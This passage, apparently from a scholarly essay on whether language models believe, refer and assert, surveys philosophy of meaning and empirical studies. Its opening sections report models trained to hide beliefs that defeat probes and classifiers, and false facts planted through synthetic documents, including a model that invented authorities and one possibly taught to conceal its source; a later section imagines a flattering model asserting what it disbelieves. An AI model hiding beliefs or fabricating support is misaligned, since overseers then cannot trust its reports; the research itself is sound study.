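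Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, therefore built 13 models that hide a belief, and checked their written reasoning to confirm that they held it. He compared four lie detectors: a judge that reads the reasoning, a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's words, and two probes on activations. In tests of ordinary prompted lies on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, the classifier and both probes did much worse. The judge still had an accuracy of 0.82 (guessing gives 0.5), but partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that show up in the reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

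A direction that researchers find may not keep its meaning. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, according to the title of a 2026 paper, so a probe fitted to isolated sentences needs to be checked again later in a dialogue.

### Planting false facts

Another approach is to make a model accept something false and see how far the change reaches. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were about events that the model's training data might cover, and others about events too recent for it, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. There were also plausible-sounding technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane. The most extreme false facts, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

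The study compared three methods. The first was to state the fact in a prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second was to edit the model's weights directly, sentence by sentence. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

To test whether the model used a false claim it had been trained on, the researchers gave it tasks that depended on the claim. For example, a model that accepts that cakes bake at 450 °F, not 350 °F, should use 450 when it writes code for a smart oven. It should also account for the extra heat when it writes safety rules for a bakery, and for the extra wear on ovens when it plans a maintenance budget. The researchers then tested whether the model would keep to the claim under pressure. One prompt told it that it had just been trained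 on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

The prompted model used the facts in related tasks but often gave them up under pressure, so it seems to have been only following the prompt. Direct editing rarely changed more than isolated aspects of a fact. The models trained on documents used most of the facts and defended them, sometimes arguing that their opponent should accept them. In probes of their activations, these facts mostly resembled true statements. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable and were represented differently inside the model. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

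The results show that a model can repeat a claim and calculate with it in one setting while rejecting it in another. Resistance to argument and use in new tasks are better signs than repetition that a model holds a claim true. But they don't fully distinguish holding a claim true from reflecting how common it is in the training text, because the training works by making the claim common there. The documents were also based on descriptions that included implications of each fact, so the training text may have already stated some of the consequences that the model had to work out in the tests.

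Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, distinguish quoting from asserting in a way Frege would have recognised. They trained Qwen3-8B on invented documents about thousands of false facts, each time putting the fact in a marked place in the prompt, so that the model would accept any new fact put there. They counted a response as a success only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning, so an answer that began with "the provided facts state" failed.

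The original model passed on simple questions 9 per cent of the time. When it went along with a false fact, it nearly always named the source. On facts it hadn't trained on, the model's pass rate was 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. On one pair of tasks, a model invented authorities to support the planted fact and dismissed the truth as outdated. The researchers then rewarded the model for not citing the prompt, which raised the pass rate further, but they acknowledge that this may only have taught the model not to mention its source.

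So they also looked inside the model with the J-lens, measuring how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the readout. In the original model, these words were prominent when the prompt contained a false fact. In the newly trained model, they were about as weak as for true facts, and as weak as in models trained only on documents about that one fact. The trained model therefore probably doesn't mark what it repeats as false. But a weak signal for "false" isn't a signal for "true". Hume's reader of a novel, for example, doesn't believe the story, but doesn't keep thinking "this is false" either.

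When a user twice questioned the answer and cited authorities against it, the model with facts in its prompt abandoned it more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. But training on a single fact also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral called orrenite, while the model with facts in its prompt kept most of that ability. Some of the single-fact models' firmness may therefore come from a greater readiness to accept invented things in general, rather than from a belief about one of them.

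## Whether the terms refer to anything outside the text

Orrenite, the mineral that researchers made up to test language models, exists only in text. Quartz might seem no different for a model that has learned only from text, because the model has never encountered any. If the model's internal states for "quartz" aren't about quartz, it can't be right or wrong about quartz, however it combines those states.

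### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words that need defining, which Harnad compared to a merry-go-round. A reader who already knows Chinese can understand the definitions, but then the meaning comes from the reader.

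Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by rules, and he proposed connecting some of the symbols to the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his proposal. The system first forms iconic representations, which preserve the patterns that objects produce on its sensors. It then reduces these to categorical representations, which keep only what it needs to identify a kind of thing. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and Harnad thought that "symbol composition alone" could produce the rest of the language. In his example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is by being told that it is a horse with stripes, without having seen one.

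Sensory categories can supply the terms of a judgment but not the "is" that joins them, for much the same reason that Rousseau and Kant gave about sensation. A horse detector and a stripe detector will both respond to a brown horse behind a striped fence, but to represent a zebra, the system has to attribute the stripes to the horse. Harnad didn't claim that sensory categories could do this. He thought that neural networks could link names to objects but couldn't combine those names, so he left composition to a symbol system. His remedy therefore assumes a system that can already predicate, and explains only what its words are about.

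### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Its replies may look sensible, but Bender and Koller argue that it can't mean anything by "coconut", because it has only ever encountered the signals.

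Bender and Koller (2020) predicted that the octopus would be exposed when someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and retell the story so that the castaways may never notice that the octopus is replying. The octopus no longer has to make a mistake in this version, so the argument relies entirely on the intuition that even faultless answers could be about nothing.

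Whether to accept that intuition depends partly on how one defines "meaning". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that if meaning is only reference, what a text-based model represents is meaningless unless something gives it reference indirectly. A defender of language models can therefore either deny that meaning is only reference or argue that text provides reference indirectly.

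### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill took the first option in 2022. In their view, called conceptual role semantics, a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states. For example, a state means "larger" partly because it leads from "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than C" to "A is larger than C". The octopus could learn that pattern from the cable.

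Different things can fit the same pattern. In the earlier example of four American cities, the vectors recorded that Seattle is next to Boston and opposite Miami on a rough square. Four people at a square card table fit those vectors just as well, and nothing in the vectors makes them about cities. A larger network of concepts would rule out the card players, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that indefinitely many coherent networks would still be possible, so something has to connect at least part of the network to the actual world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) agrees that a matching structure isn't enough by itself, but still treats it as a real possibility that text-only models represent the world.

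*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that Piantadosi and Hill conflate two questions. Models obviously relate their representations systematically, but this doesn't show that the representations are about the world. A person can check the sentence "snow is white" against snow itself, a step the paper calls disquotation, but a language model can only compare the sentence with other sentences. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that conceptual roles in people involve representations of things that people had before language, and that models lack these earlier representations. But it accepts that models can develop representations that track the world.

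Conceptual roles are most convincing as an account of words that don't name anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the meaning of a logical word such as "and" may consist entirely in its role. The "is" of identity seems to be such a word, since understanding "Hesperus is Phosphorus" mostly means knowing that whatever is true of one is true of the other. If so, a model could learn this "is" from text alone, even if none of its terms referred to anything. A system with only Harnad's sensory categories would have terms that refer to things, but it would still lack the "is" of identity.

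### Reference through causal history

The other option is externalism, the view that what a state is about depends partly on its connections with things outside the system. On Saul Kripke's account of names, someone first names a thing, and later speakers refer to it because they picked up the name from earlier speakers. They needn't have encountered the thing or know much about it.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply this kind of theory to AI. In their example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The calculation doesn't answer her question, because the same program trained on different data could have predicted people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that the output is about credit risk because of its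 causal history. They argue that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings, and adapt Kripke's to suit machines.

The example also leaves it unclear what SmartCredit's "550" refers to. The system was trained on millions of old cases to match the scores that human assessors had given. Its causal history connects it to credit risk only through the assessors' opinions, so one could equally say that "550" is about how an assessor would have scored Lucie.

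Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, consider whether a model's text inherits its meaning from human text, as a photocopy does from its original. They argue that even new sentences can inherit meaning. This account has difficulty with a model that uses a new name for a new thing, because the name has no earlier human use to inherit meaning from. They suggest that beliefs, desires and intentions in the model could explain such cases.

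*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words have literal meaning only if whatever produces them has the right kinds of intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. It also argues that deferring to human usage can't replace these intentions. But this argument concerns the words a model outputs. Cells in the visual system can represent edges without intending anything, so a lack of intentions doesn't show that a model's activations represent nothing.

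### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to show that activations can be about the world. They first separate five things that researchers call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations | "Dog" and an image of a dog |
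| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog" and "pet" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Both use "dog" for the same concept |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | "Dog" and a database of facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. Harnad proposes grounding symbols in sensing and action, but this leaves open what makes a sensory representation about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network trained on complete recordings of what millions of people have sensed and done. It would have rich sensory connections, but like a language model, it would only predict the next item in records of other people's interactions with the world.

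They set two conditions for referential grounding. The state must carry information about something, and a process such as evolution or learning must have selected the state because it carries that information. The second condition explains how a state can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, because smoke wasn't selected to carry that information. A cell that evolved to detect edges misrepresents the scene if it fires when there is no edge.

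Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the training text were dealing with the world. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have told them, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. The second condition is harder to meet, since predicting the next token seems to be a task about text. But developers usually train a model further on human ratings, which reward true answers among other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, it acquires the function of carrying information about the facts. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone can have this effect where strict rules govern the text, as with the network that learned Othello. The peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps both conditions and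 concludes that language models can meet them without images or a body.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disputes the second condition. It argues that a model's features represent co-occurrence statistics after the first stage of training, and that further training shifts them towards representing human beliefs. For example, if raters think that bats are blind and reward the model for agreeing, whether bats can see has no effect on which of the model's states training preserves.

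This seems to be the most serious objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from ratings. They note that a representation needn't be accurate, since prey animals often react to predators that aren't there. But real predators helped shape that reaction, and the question is whether facts or opinions shaped the model's states. The objection is weaker when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a model is rewarded only if its program runs.

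Other critics reject this whole approach to meaning. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) calls a world model "a representation without a practice", and holds that making it richer brings it no closer to meaning. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that the models directly represent only a class of appropriate text that their makers constructed. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, points out that engineers also select the internal states of a simple industrial controller because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller represents something, because they don't think content requires a mind or understanding.

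### Pictures and robots

On Harnad's view, a camera or a body is the right kind of remedy for a model whose words are not connected to the world. The octopus argument is also much weaker if the octopus can see coconuts. For Piantadosi and Hill, pictures would add relations among a model's concepts, but the model could have meaning without pictures. For an externalist, a photograph of a dog provides a shorter causal chain to the dog than a sentence does, but either is enough for reference.

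Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to refer to things outside the text. They argue that CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, fails their second condition for reference because nothing in its training tests it against the facts. This is hard to reconcile with what they say about Othello. If training a network to predict moves can select for states that track the board, training it to match captions to photographs could select for states that track the things photographed.

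Their argument about robots is stronger. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks "bring me an apple" into steps such as finding the apple and picking it up, and separate software moves the robot. The language model doesn't learn from whether the robot succeeds, so having a body doesn't change what its states are about. By contrast, in 2020 Hill and colleagues trained an agent that explored a virtual room, looked at an object and received the text "This is a dax". It later earned rewards for picking up a dax when told to, so its training depended on connecting the word with the object.

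In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are more like this agent. The models' training combines images, language, and the robot's bodily states and actions, and some internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. The post also suggests that these states may track features of the world that people have no concepts for.

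### What evidence would count

Behaviour can't serve as evidence in the retold octopus story, because the octopus's answers are as good as anyone's. The other theories allow for different kinds of evidence. For conceptual role semantics, it would be enough to show that a model's states have the right effects on one another, which researchers can test by changing one state and checking what the model then infers.

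If reference depends on history, inspecting a finished network isn't enough to establish whether its states refer to anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a person who lacks that person's history. On a strict historical theory, Swampman's thoughts are about nothing. On the same theory, if an accident produced an exact copy of a language model's weights, the copy's states wouldn't refer to anything, even though every probe and patch would give the same results as on the original. Some people reject such theories for this reason. The paper favours Nicholas Shea's account, which relaxes the requirement of an evolutionary history.

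Researchers could test the claim about ratings by rewarding a model for true answers on subjects that the raters know well, then examining its states on a popular misconception that the ratings never covered. If the states that the training strengthened match the facts, this would suggest that the training selected for information about the world, whereas a match with the misconception would favour the view that the states represent human beliefs. The result could depend on the original training text, so the researchers would need to compare the model before and after the ratings.

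### Structure without reference, and reference without structure

How terms combine into a claim and what they refer to need separate explanations. Consider a formal system that starts with the strings *aRb* and *bRc*, and has the rule that from *xRy* and *yRz* one may write *xRz*. It produces *aRc* but never *cRa*, so the order of the letters matters, and the rule works for any letters. But *R* could stand for "is taller than" or "is an ancestor of", and *a* could stand for a mountain or a grandmother, so the system has the structure of a set of claims without being about anything.

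A smoke detector has the opposite combination. Its makers designed it to respond to smoke, so it is wrong when steam sets it off, and it plausibly represents smoke under Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions. But it makes the same noise whether the smoke comes from the toaster or the curtains. That noise has no parts that could stand for the smoke and its source, so it can't represent one as coming from the other.

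If the detector were connected to the formal system so that *a* appeared whenever there was smoke, *a* would be linked to the world, but *R* would still be uninterpreted. Cappelen and Dever also treat reference and predication as separate problems, with a different theory for each.

Even if someone proved that CLIP's vector for "horse" refers to horses, CLIP would be no better able to distinguish a horse eating grass from grass eating a horse. And a language model can bind Ann to pie when it reads about an Ann who doesn't exist.

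## Criteria for affirming that one thing is another

A language model can connect Ann with pie without affirming that Ann loves pie. Philosophers disagree about what affirming it would require. Their criteria concern how a system's thoughts fit together, what it does with them, what best explains its behaviour, or whether anyone can hold it responsible for what it says. These criteria can support opposite conclusions about the same system, so a researcher who reports that a model "believes" something should specify which one they are using.

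### Recombining thoughts

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans argued that thoughts are made of abilities we can reuse in other thoughts. Someone who thinks that the cup is red uses an ability to think about the cup and an ability to think of things as red. If they can also think that the bowl is white, they must be able to think that the bowl is red and that the cup is white. Evans called this the generality constraint.

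Evans's generality constraint resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity, but systematicity is an empirical claim about thinkers, whereas Evans was saying what counts as a thought. If a creature could respond to a red cup but could never represent a red bowl, Evans would not credit it with the thought that the cup is red.

Researchers could train a network on red cups and white bowls, leave out every red bowl, and check whether it can follow a sentence about one. This works with small networks or invented words, but a large model's training text probably already mentions red bowls. Kim and Linzen's networks would do badly on such a test, because they often failed when "hedgehog" first appeared as an object.

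It is unclear which recombinations of concepts a thinker must be able to form. Evans required only those that make sense, so a thinker need not be able to think that the cup is a prime number. Elisabeth Camp has argued against this limit, because we can understand such sentences well enough to draw conclusions from them.

Evans's condition also concerns which thoughts a system can have, and affirming a thought requires more than having it. A simple program with ten nouns and ten adjectives can print all hundred sentences of the form "the cup is red". Evans would deny that the program has any of these thoughts, because he also required a thinker to know what it would be for a thought to be true. But even a person who understands all hundred sentences might not affirm any of them.

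### Predicating as an act

Frege treated propositions as abstract objects that the mind grasps. Scott Soames and Peter Hanks, whose views Cappelen and Dever discuss, instead treat them as types of act that thinkers perform. On their view, to think that Lucie is a high-risk borrower is to think of Lucie, think of being high risk, and predicate that property of her. Everyone who thinks this performs the same type of act, and that type is the proposition.

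Soames leaves predication undefined, just as he thinks we can leave negation undefined. Hanks explains predication as sorting things into groups. His simplest example is a wasp that people have trained with sugar-laced explosives to find landmines. On his view, when the wasp flies to an object, it predicates the smell of TNT of that object.

Soames and Hanks also disagree about whether predicating a property of a thing commits a thinker to the thing having that property. Soames thinks it doesn't, because we can imagine a thing as red without taking it to be red. Hanks thinks it does, because sorting a thing with the green things is a mistake if it isn't green. Geach's example, "if the cup is red, it is mine", is awkward for Hanks because it seems to predicate redness of the cup without any commitment. Hanks replies that words like "if" cancel the commitment.

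Cappelen and Dever use these ideas to ask whether SmartCredit, their imaginary credit-scoring network, predicates high risk of Lucie or only refers to her and to high risk. They suggest that a state counts as predicating if its function is to produce judgments that guide action. They leave open whether that function comes from the designers' intentions, from something like the system's own survival, or from the goals of the people and the system together. A researcher would therefore have to find a state that combines Lucie with high risk and establish its function.

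That can be difficult even when the training is known. In another of their examples, a bank trains a program to approve loans that are unlikely to default, then retrains it to minimise the money lost through its mistakes. Afterwards it may approve more loans that default. The program now makes more errors if "yes" still means "safe from default", but not if it has come to mean "safe from costly default".

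The wasp raises a similar problem because, as Cappelen and Dever concede, nothing settles what it judges. "This smells of TNT" and "there is sugar here" would explain its flight equally well. Hanks's standard is therefore easy to meet, but a system that meets it may not affirm anything definite. Cappelen and Dever don't endorse any of these theories, and one of them doubts that assertion is a useful category.

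### Standards for a belief inside the network

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose looking inside a language model for a state that marks sentences as true or false. They count such a state as a belief to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

One proposed criterion is accuracy, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. The internal state should therefore correctly classify most sentences as true or false on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Similarly, people interpreting an unknown language start by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, though not necessarily about harder ones, such as monetary policy. But accuracy isn't enough, because in any list of settled facts, the true sentences are also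 the ones that are easy to verify online. A probe could detect that property instead of truth, as the failures on negated sentences suggest.

Coherence means the marks should respect logic and meaning. If the model marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. The same method of reading the marks should work for sentences joined by "and". Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, the model should mark the number of stars in the Milky Way as either even or odd, but not both, even though nobody knows the number. However, the sentences that are true in an imaginary world are also coherent with one another.

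Uniformity requires one method of reading the marks that works for cities, numbers and people. The marks needn't all be in the same layer. If a model evaluates "A and B" by first evaluating A and B, the mark for the whole sentence might appear in a later layer than the marks for A and B. A method that took this into account would still be uniform.

Finally, the model has to use the marks. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. In most situations it is less obvious what output to expect, because a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them would both do better with true beliefs but would say different things.

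Herrmann and Levinstein accept that these standards partly reflect what is convenient for researchers. A model that tracks truth differently for each subject would fail the uniformity standard, but we credit people with beliefs without requiring them to have a single brain pattern for truth. The accuracy standard also counts against a model that has drawn sensible conclusions from misleading data. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but reasonableness is much harder to test. A model that fails their standards may therefore still have beliefs that researchers can't easily measure.

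### Belief as what best explains behaviour

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson held that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain what it does, without requiring any particular internal state. This view is known as interpretationism. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that beliefs and desires have to be attributed together. A system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. For example, taking an umbrella is evidence that someone believes it will rain, but only if they want to stay dry.

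Chalmers contrasts Davidson, whose interpreter could use only behaviour, with David Lewis, whose interpreter could use every physical fact about the system. Interpretability researchers are more like Lewis's interpreter, because they can inspect every activation.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that producing text gives a language model enough ways to act, since a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs. They also note that coding agents make plans, run tests and change their approach when something fails, and that it is natural to explain this behavior by what the agents believe about the code. But users set the agents' goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last.

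Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as a more serious problem, because a small change in wording can produce a very different answer. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The danger of the second reply is that one could explain away any inconsistency as a lie. They leave the question open and call for more research on how stable the models' behaviour is.

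Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide some criteria in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They tested nine models on deciding whether to screen patients for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and playing Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. For each of 500 cases in each area, they asked a model 16 questions. Some were about probabilities, such as how likely a given player was to be the werewolf, and others were about decisions, such as whether to vote that player out or accept a bet.

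If the model has a degree of belief *z* that the player is the werewolf, this one number should predict its answers to all 16 questions. For each yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* + *β* log(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

where *P* is the probability that the model says yes. They fitted *α* and *β* separately for each decision and kept *β* positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If *α* is 0 and *β* is 4, a belief of 0.6 gives a 0.84 probability of "yes" and a belief of 0.4 gives 0.16. With a larger *β*, the model comes closer to always saying yes above 0.5 and no below it.

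The researchers inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others in new cases. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Less capable models were much less predictable. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

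They also compared questions that should have the same answer. A bet that wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability that the player is the werewolf is above a third. Models should therefore make the same choices when offered this bet as when told to act whenever that probability is above a third, but weaker models often bet only at a higher probability. The strongest models largely lacked this difference.

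Smolin and Wilder tested whether beliefs belong to a model or to a single conversation. They had two models reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict those given after another. So a model's conversations share much, but not all, of what we would naturally call its beliefs.

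People can be somewhat inconsistent and still have beliefs, so some inconsistency in a model doesn't rule out beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' measured probabilities are rarely exactly coherent but generally need only modest adjustments to become so.

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, objects that behaviour can always be mimicry. The paper's example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to people's unintended cues. When a child or a crow passes a test of intelligence, we also know that its brain is related to ours, but we have no such background knowledge about a language model. An interpretationist could answer that further behavioural tests exposed Hans, who failed when nobody he could see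 knew the answer. But someone had to think of that test, and it is hard to know which tests would expose a language model. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

### Answering for what one says

Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that when we say someone knows something, we both describe their internal state and place them in what he called the space of reasons, where people justify what they say. Robert Brandom built a theory of assertion on this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his account, someone who asserts that a cup is red takes on a duty to defend the claim if challenged, allows others to rely on it, and accepts its consequences, such as that the cup is coloured and isn't blue all over.

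Brandom contrasts this person with a parrot that has learned to squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it doesn't treat "red" as implying or ruling out anything else. To test a model, one could ask for its reasons, work out what its claim implies, and check whether it accepts those implications. Cappelen and Dever quote a related rule from John MacFarlane, that anyone who makes an assertion is committed to withdrawing it if it turns out to be untrue.

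Brian Cantwell Smith sets a higher standard in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgment, which requires a commitment to the world itself. A system that judges must care whether its representations fit the things they represent, and defer to the world when they don't. He held that the AI systems of the time, including deep networks, could only reckon. There seems to be no way to test for caring except by observing what a system does when its representations are wrong.

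Recent work on whether chatbots assert things often focuses on responsibility. In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two conditions for assertion. The system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text fails the first condition. Further training for correctness may let it meet that condition, but it would still fail the second. By contrast, Goldstein and Levinstein report that Cappelen and Dever now infer directly from what language models do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, that the models have beliefs and desires.

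In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger had relied on the chatbot's claim as he would on an assertion, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for it.

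The commitment account fits speech better than private thought. A person alone on an island can judge that a cup is red, though nobody is there to challenge them. Brandom could reply that they learned to judge by taking part in conversations where people challenged one another. Language models learn from records of such conversations, and it is debatable whether that resembles taking part in them.

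### A red cup that turns out to be blue

Suppose someone tells a model: "The cup on the table is red. Red cups go in the dishwasher, and blue cups have to be washed by hand." Later they show it a photograph in which the cup is blue.

The photograph conflicts with the sentence only if the model makes an identity judgment, that the cup in the picture is the cup it has read about. Otherwise, the model could represent one red cup and one blue cup without contradiction. Someone might also have painted the cup in the meantime, so a good test would state that the photograph shows the same cup at the time of the original description.

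| Approach | What a researcher would check |
|---|---|
| Evans: generality | Whether the model can also represent the cup as white and a bowl as blue |
| Soames, Hanks, and Cappelen and Dever: acts | Whether a state attributes blue to the cup and has the function of guiding what the model does |
| Herrmann and Levinstein: internal standards | Whether the mark for "true" moves from "the cup is red" to "the cup is blue", and whether the model uses it |
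| Dennett and Davidson: interpretation | Whether one degree of belief that the cup is blue explains the model's answers and choices |
| Sellars and Brandom: commitment | Whether the model withdraws "red", along with whatever depended on it, and can give its reason |

A model that names the last colour it encountered would also change its answer from red to blue. Researchers should therefore show some models the photograph before the sentence. If the photograph is the better evidence, the answer should be "blue" in both orders.

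Correcting the colour should also change what the model infers from it. When the user asks how to wash the cup, the model should now recommend hand-washing. It should also give compatible answers when it chooses a matching saucer, writes a label for the cup or bets on its colour.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether this rules out beliefs in a language model, since its weights stay fixed during a conversation. They reply that its activations can still change, so it could meet Helton's condition during the conversation. In a new conversation, the model would have no record of the cup. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief must be over time.

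Repetition is another test. Suppose that red and blue are equally likely at first, that the speaker is right nine times out of ten, and that the photograph is right 99 times out of 100. After the speaker says red, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of red. After the photograph shows blue, the odds of red are 9 to 99, a probability of about 0.08.

If the speaker says "the cup is red" twice more without looking again, the probability should stay at 0.08, because the speaker has provided no new evidence. A model that treated each repetition as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 9 each time, raising its probability for red to 0.45 and then to 0.88. It would be tracking how often the text says that the cup is red rather than what colour the cup is.

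### Where the approaches disagree

A machine that sorts blue and red cups into separate bins predicates colours of them in Hanks's sense, as the wasp predicates a smell. It fails Evans's condition if it can represent nothing else about a cup. Brandom would say that the machine, like the parrot, responds to colours without applying concepts of them.

A flattering model is harder to classify. Suppose it has seen the photograph and recommends washing the cup by hand, but says "the cup is red" because the user keeps insisting on it. If its activations mark "the cup is blue" as true and its advice depends on that mark, Herrmann and Levinstein would have good reason to say that it believes the cup is blue. An interpretationist would probably agree and also attribute to it a desire to please the user. But if the model can assert anything, Brandom would treat it as committed to the claim that the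 cup is red. These conclusions are compatible, because people who lie also commit themselves to things they don't believe. The theories concern different senses of "affirm", which can mean either believing or asserting.

Other disagreements are substantive. A model might answer every question about the cup consistently but represent truth in one way for sentences and in an unrelated way for pictures. An interpretationist would credit it with a belief about the cup, while Herrmann and Levinstein would count the lack of uniformity against the model. Even if the model also withdrew its mistakes and gave good reasons, Butlin and Viebahn would deny that it asserted anything unless the people it dealt with could sanction it.

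### What researchers can test inside a network

Recombination is the easiest of these criteria to test. Researchers can already swap the tags that bind attributes to entities, so they could swap the colours of the cup and the bowl and check whether the washing advice for both changes. It is harder to find out which combinations appeared in the model's training data.

They could also test whether the model uses its representation of the cup's colour. Herrmann and Levinstein think such tests are difficult for beliefs in general, because researchers rarely know what else affects a model's output, but the prediction for the cup is unusually clear. Pushing "the cup is blue" towards false and "the cup is red" towards true should change the advice from hand washing to the dishwasher, while leaving the advice about other objects unchanged.

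A similar experiment bears on the dispute between Soames and Hanks. Researchers could compare a model's activations for "the cup is blue" and "suppose the cup is blue". If removing some component from the activations for the plain statement made the model treat it as a supposition, this would fit Soames's view that commitment is added to predication. If removing a component from the activations for the supposition made the model treat it as fact, this would fit Hanks's view that supposing cancels a commitment. A network might work in both ways, and it needn't work as people do.

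Interpretationists don't need internal evidence, but Smolin and Wilder suggest that a behavioural test can specify what researchers should look for inside a model. One could infer the model's degree of belief from its 16 answers, train a probe to predict that number from the activations, and change the corresponding activations. If a single internal state caused the answers, all of them should shift together.

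Some of the other conditions depend on facts outside the network. On Cappelen and Dever's proposal, a state's function may depend on its training or its designers' intentions. Whether anyone is accountable for a model's claims depends on the people who run it. If two companies ran identical copies of a model and only one promised to compensate customers for its mistakes, no probe of the networks could detect that difference.
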